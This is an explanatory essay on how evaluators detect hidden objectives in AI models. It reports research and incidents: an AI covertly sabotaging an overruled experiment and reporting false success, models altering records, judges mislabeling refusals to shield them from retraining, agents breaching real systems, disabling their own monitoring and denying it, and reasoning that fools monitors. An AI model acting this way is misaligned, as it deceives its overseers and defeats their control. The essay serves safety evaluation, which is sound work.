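Looking inside a system doesn't settle what its goal is either, according to Rajcic and Søgaard, because two systems can pursue the same goal with quite different internal machinery. A goal can also depend partly on the environment. A mouse that has learned to find cheese might be tracking only something yellow, in which case cheese is its goal partly because of the maze it is in. To test the idea, they trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than guessing.

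That experiment is weak evidence about language models. The classifiers read the raw weights of very simple networks, whereas people who audit language models usually study activations while the model processes meaningful text. Rajcic and Søgaard also acknowledge that the classifiers' limitations might explain the result.

Their conceptual argument is stronger, but an evaluator rarely needs to identify one exact goal. The bakery can tell that it shouldn't trust the agent's deletions without knowing whether the agent favours an oven for its brand or its colour. A proposed goal is useful if it predicts what the agent will do in situations nobody has tried. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using goals as a practical tool this way, provided that researchers state their assumptions. They would rather observe agents in realistic simulations than search for a goal inside them.

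### An audit with a known answer

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic planted a hidden objective in a model and tested whether auditors could find it. Because they had planted the objective, they had a correct answer to grade against, which an auditor of an ordinary model doesn't have.

The objective concerned reward models, which imitate human judgement to score a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 flaws that reward models might have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up documents describing all 52 flaws, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

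The model also exploited the five that Marks and colleagues had held back, and new ones they introduced during testing. The only thing these behaviours had in common was the model's learned belief that reward models liked them. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had acquired a general goal of pleasing reward models. This is a fair reply to the worry about the mouse, because the proposed goal predicted behaviour that the training hadn't directly encouraged.

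At first the model readily admitted its goal, so the researchers also trained it not to. They then gave it to four teams that didn't know how they had trained it. After a period of open investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the others that shared it. The teams' techniques included these:

| Technique | What the teams found |
|---|---|
| Chatting with the model | Many oddities, such as chocolate in a sushi recipe, with vague excuses |
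| Asking it to rate its own character | A score of 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy |
| Writing the opening of its answer for it | Occasional remarks about taking care not to mention reward models |
| Sparse autoencoders, which pick out concepts in a model's activations | A link between the oddities and training text about reward models' flaws |
| Searching the training data | The documents that described the flaws |

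Three teams identified both the cause and the 52 flaws, but the fourth, which had no access to the training data, did not. Finding the documents was the breakthrough, because a team could then read the list of flaws in them or prompt the model for everything it had learned about the subject.

Comparing four teams is weak evidence by itself. If data access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, the chance that it was the team without the data would still be one in four. The teams' accounts of how they reached the answer are better evidence that the data mattered.

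In a later study of individual techniques, the researchers had the model write both sides of a conversation. The model had learned to hide its goal when writing as the assistant, but not when writing as the user, and the imaginary user sometimes asked about the fictional research that described the flaws. Marks later said that this technique worked only marginally, and that having the model narrate a story about the assistant worked much better.

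The main limitation is that the researchers planted this objective with documents that spelled it out. A model might instead acquire a goal gradually because training happened to reward it, and then no document would describe it. Marks thinks it plausible that the documents helped every technique, since they gave the model words for its own goal. When the researchers gave the model an empty prompt, 2.4% of what it wrote revealed something about the flaws, and Marks attributes this result entirely to how they trained it.

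The game also used only one model, which had a hidden objective, so its results can't show how often auditors would report a hidden objective in a model without one.

### Simulated agents that act on their own

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for objectives that nobody had planted. They placed models from six developers in simulated workplaces, where another AI system played the people. They ran each main scenario 20 times per model and had GPT-5.5 classify the results.

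In one scenario, an agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, and the project lead has overruled the objection. As this agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid this from the team in 11 of them. In the run that Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, it reasoned that the team would restart a cancelled job and that the key was "to intervene subtly". It secretly made the experiment ineffective, reported a success, and admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked pointed questions.

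Gemini's written reasoning in that run weighs open resistance and rejects it, which doesn't fit an honest mistake. Gemini also acted to defeat the task, which doesn't fit recklessness in carrying it out.

The other 11 models each interfered in 2 to 13 of their runs, but only one of them hid it, and only once. An agent that overrides its instructions and tells people so is disobedient, but its objective isn't hidden, and the team can respond. But 20 runs are too few to show that a model never acts covertly. By the method Lynch and colleagues used for their error bars, a model with no covert cases in 20 runs could still act covertly up to about 16% of the time.

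In another scenario, the user is a company founder who wants help hiding a suspicious payment from investors. GPT-5.5 altered company records in 13 of 20 runs. In another run it refused, explaining that the founder's figure would mislead the investors, and in another it disobeyed the founder and warned them. The same model in the same situation sometimes seemed to miss the harm, sometimes recognised it and stopped, and sometimes acted on its own judgement. An evaluator who read the trace of only one run could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the model.

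Lynch and colleagues had no reliable automatic judge for some gradual conduct because each message looked reasonable by itself, much like the pieces of a split task. In one simulation, a company's leaders told Claude Opus 4.5 to drop a concern about a misleading safety result. The model then gave a hesitant employee evidence and helped word a message to outsiders.

The researchers searched for scenarios that would make models fail and adjusted those scenarios while testing particular models. The rates show that these failures recur under the right conditions, but readers can't use the rates to rank the models or predict how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

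### Changing what a label is for

In the same work, Lynch and colleagues ran a much cleaner test of motive. They asked models to judge whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 had followed an instruction in each of 18 transcripts. It had refused on ethical grounds every time, so the correct answer was always no. The researchers kept the transcripts the same and changed one sentence about how the company would use the labels.

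Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly called the refusals obedient in 74.4% of its answers when the prompt said that training would discourage whatever the judge labelled disobedient. The error rate was 3.3% when the prompt said that training would discourage whatever the judge labelled obedient. For Claude Mythos Preview, the rates were 85.6% and 16.7%. Its error rate was 27.8% when the prompt mentioned no consequence.

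A judge that had just misread the transcripts would have made about as many mistakes either way, so the difference is strong evidence that the stated consequence affected the label. Some of the judges' reasoning was also explicit about protecting the refusals from being trained away.

Under the original instructions, a judge could reason that refusing a harmful request follows the developer's higher rules. When the researchers changed the instructions to rule out this argument, the Claude judges' error rates fell to between 6.7% and 23.3%, and several judges often declined to give a label. Lynch and colleagues don't count declining as a failure, because it lets people know that the judge objects. In another version, they kept the original instructions but added a formal option to decline. The Claude judges mostly took it, but several still gave the wrong label in 4.4% to 26.7% of their answers.

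Four judges from other developers made far fewer errors in the original test, between 1.1% and 14.4%, but the researchers had chosen subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. Other models might make the same kind of error on different subjects.

Anyone who saw only the label would have seen no sign of the judge's goal. Language models also graded many of the misuse tests and labelled the traces used to assess monitors, so an evaluator who relies on their verdicts has reason to check whether those verdicts change depending on what the models are told the verdicts are for.

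### How much the agent has to discover

A low rate of harmful actions can mean that a model refused to do harm, or that it never got far enough to face the choice. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) distinguish these cases in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*. They gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an older open model, a goal that it could preserve only by doing harm. The goals ranged from avoiding ten minutes offline to saving a hundred lives, and the harms ranged from sending a routine message in a colleague's name to leaving somebody to die.

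The study tests how far the model would go to pursue a goal, and how much this depends on the set-up. It doesn't test whether anyone could find a hidden goal, because the researchers stated these goals openly.

For each of 94 conflicts, Jaipersaud and Creager wrote a mailbox of eight messages containing the facts. Every mailbox also described a harmless action that the agent could take instead. This served as a control, since an agent that acted only because its mail seemed to call for action had a way to do so without hurting anyone. The researchers then varied how much the agent had to work out, with 1,880 runs of each version:

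| What the agent started with | Did harm | Refused | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| The messages, and a note calling the harmful action the only way to save its goal | 45% | 32% | 23% |
| The messages only | 25% | 33% | 42% |
| An unopened mailbox | 3% | 13% | 84% |

The "neither" column includes runs in which the agent took the harmless action or passed the matter to somebody else. The harmful rate is a product of two numbers:

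share of runs that do harm = share that end in harm or refusal × share of those that end in harm

With the note, this is 0.768 × 0.590, or 0.453. With the unopened mailbox, it is about 0.158 × 0.176, or 0.028. A test that reported only the 3% would make the agent seem well behaved, even though it refused in just 13% of runs. A more capable model might find the conflict far more often, and we can infer little from the 3% about what it would do then.

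The model's choices also depended on how it had to answer. When one prompt contained all the facts of a conflict, the average probability of choosing harm was 37.5% if the model had to pick one of two letters. It chose harm in 47.8% of answers when it described its next action in words, and in 73.8% when it had to call a tool. In one conflict, the model was almost certain to refuse when it picked a letter but did harm in all ten of its tool calls. A model can therefore seem much safer when evaluators ask what it would do than when they watch it act.

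The results come from one model, and some of the labels are uncertain. One of the researchers checked 30 runs and agreed with the automatic judge on 25 of them, but agreed on only 6 of the 10 runs in which the agent had the messages without the note.

### Models that recognise a test

Another problem with each of these experiments is that a model may treat it as a test. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in an evaluation in 12 of its 20 runs. It acted covertly in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to show that suspecting a test changed its behaviour. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it.

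Developers can alter a model's activations to check whether recognizing a test affects its behavior. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment on an older scenario in which models could resort to blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did so in the ordinary version. When researchers suppressed the activations that represented being tested, the blackmail rate rose to about 7%, so the original score of zero was partly due to the model recognizing the test.

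### Attributing real incidents

Studying real incidents avoids the need for artificial scenarios, but investigators still have to work out why the model acted as it did. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access.

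In July, Anthropic described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it regretted making such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed" and attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. The models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue, and had kept pursuing the exercise even when this could do harm.

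The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software in a real public repository. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time, and the copies classified 79% of the pieces as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly stated this in about 1% of its steps. The model could evidently recognise the evidence, so a simple lack of understanding doesn't explain its conduct.

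The researchers also restarted the model partway through the trace and changed what it saw:

| Change | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Clues that the systems were real | Acknowledged this more often, but acted much as before |
| A plain statement that the target was real | Never continued with the original action, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative |
| A reminder of what the exercise allowed, just before it acted | Stopped in 90% of runs |
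| The same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% of runs |

Recklessness fits both results. If the model had simply been mistaken, the clues should have changed its actions as well as its words, and if its goal had been to harm real systems, the plain statement shouldn't have stopped it. The reminder's effect faded, which suggests that the model continued partly because it had already started.

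Restarting a trace has its own weaknesses because the edits may look unnatural and the model inherits whatever it had already done. Researchers have more experience interpreting written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions, which is the main reason Anthropic trusts them more than these experiments.

In one of the other two incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It became much less likely to proceed when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. In the other incident, an internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that the systems were real, but it carried on in most reruns, so its good conduct may have been luck.

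Anthropic found no attempt at concealment by Mythos 5 and no goal beyond the assigned exercises. But the model's answers to follow-up questions contradicted one another, and it acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when told that the operators wouldn't read them, compared with 13% otherwise. The finding of no concealment is therefore better supported for the model's actions than for its statements about its beliefs.

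According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI described two cases in October in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI said that this might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

A false denial would be expected from a model with a hidden objective, but it could also come from one that described its own work incorrectly or had learned in training that graders dislike admissions. It would help to know whether the agents would still weaken the monitoring when doing so didn't advance their task. If they would, over-persistence would be a much less likely explanation.

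### Written reasoning as evidence

Written reasoning provided the clearest evidence of motive in Gemini's sabotage and in the judges' wrong labels, but it can also mislead an evaluator. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness. The monitors would have caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model repeatedly insisted that it was in a simulation, which convinced the monitor that no real harm was occurring.

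Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not writing about them. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

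A monitor that counted only the shortcuts discussed in the reasoning would have recorded a large improvement. Google cites the case to illustrate why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. That reasoning is useful to evaluators largely because training hasn't taught the model to make it look good.

If a model's reasoning states a plan to deceive, that is strong evidence of a hidden goal, just as a user's admission is strong evidence of harmful intent. But reasoning that contains nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence that the model has no hidden goal, especially if training has penalised suspicious statements.

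### Whether the methods would detect a higher risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe, widespread and undetected misalignment is very unlikely in the models it covers. The evidence comes from experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers designed training to go wrong, an examination of how Anthropic trained these models, and direct tests of their behaviour. The report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in situations that are hard to find.

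METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

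That doubt matters because a clean audit is informative only if the audit would usually find something in a misaligned model. Suppose 5% of models have a hidden objective and an audit finds nothing in 95% of those that don't. A clean result then lowers the probability of a hidden objective from 5% to about 1.4% if the audit misses a quarter of them, but only to about 4.7% if it misses nine-tenths. Anthropic's experiment with the four teams can't provide the true miss rate, because the researchers had planted the objective.

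The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but METR says Anthropic made no redactions and the conclusions didn't change. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

The security incidents show what Anthropic's methods can miss. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's. It had never tested models on a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since added one. In a simulated replica of the incident, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took seriously harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. But the newer models took these actions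 only after stating, correctly in this case, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about predicting what they would do on a real network.
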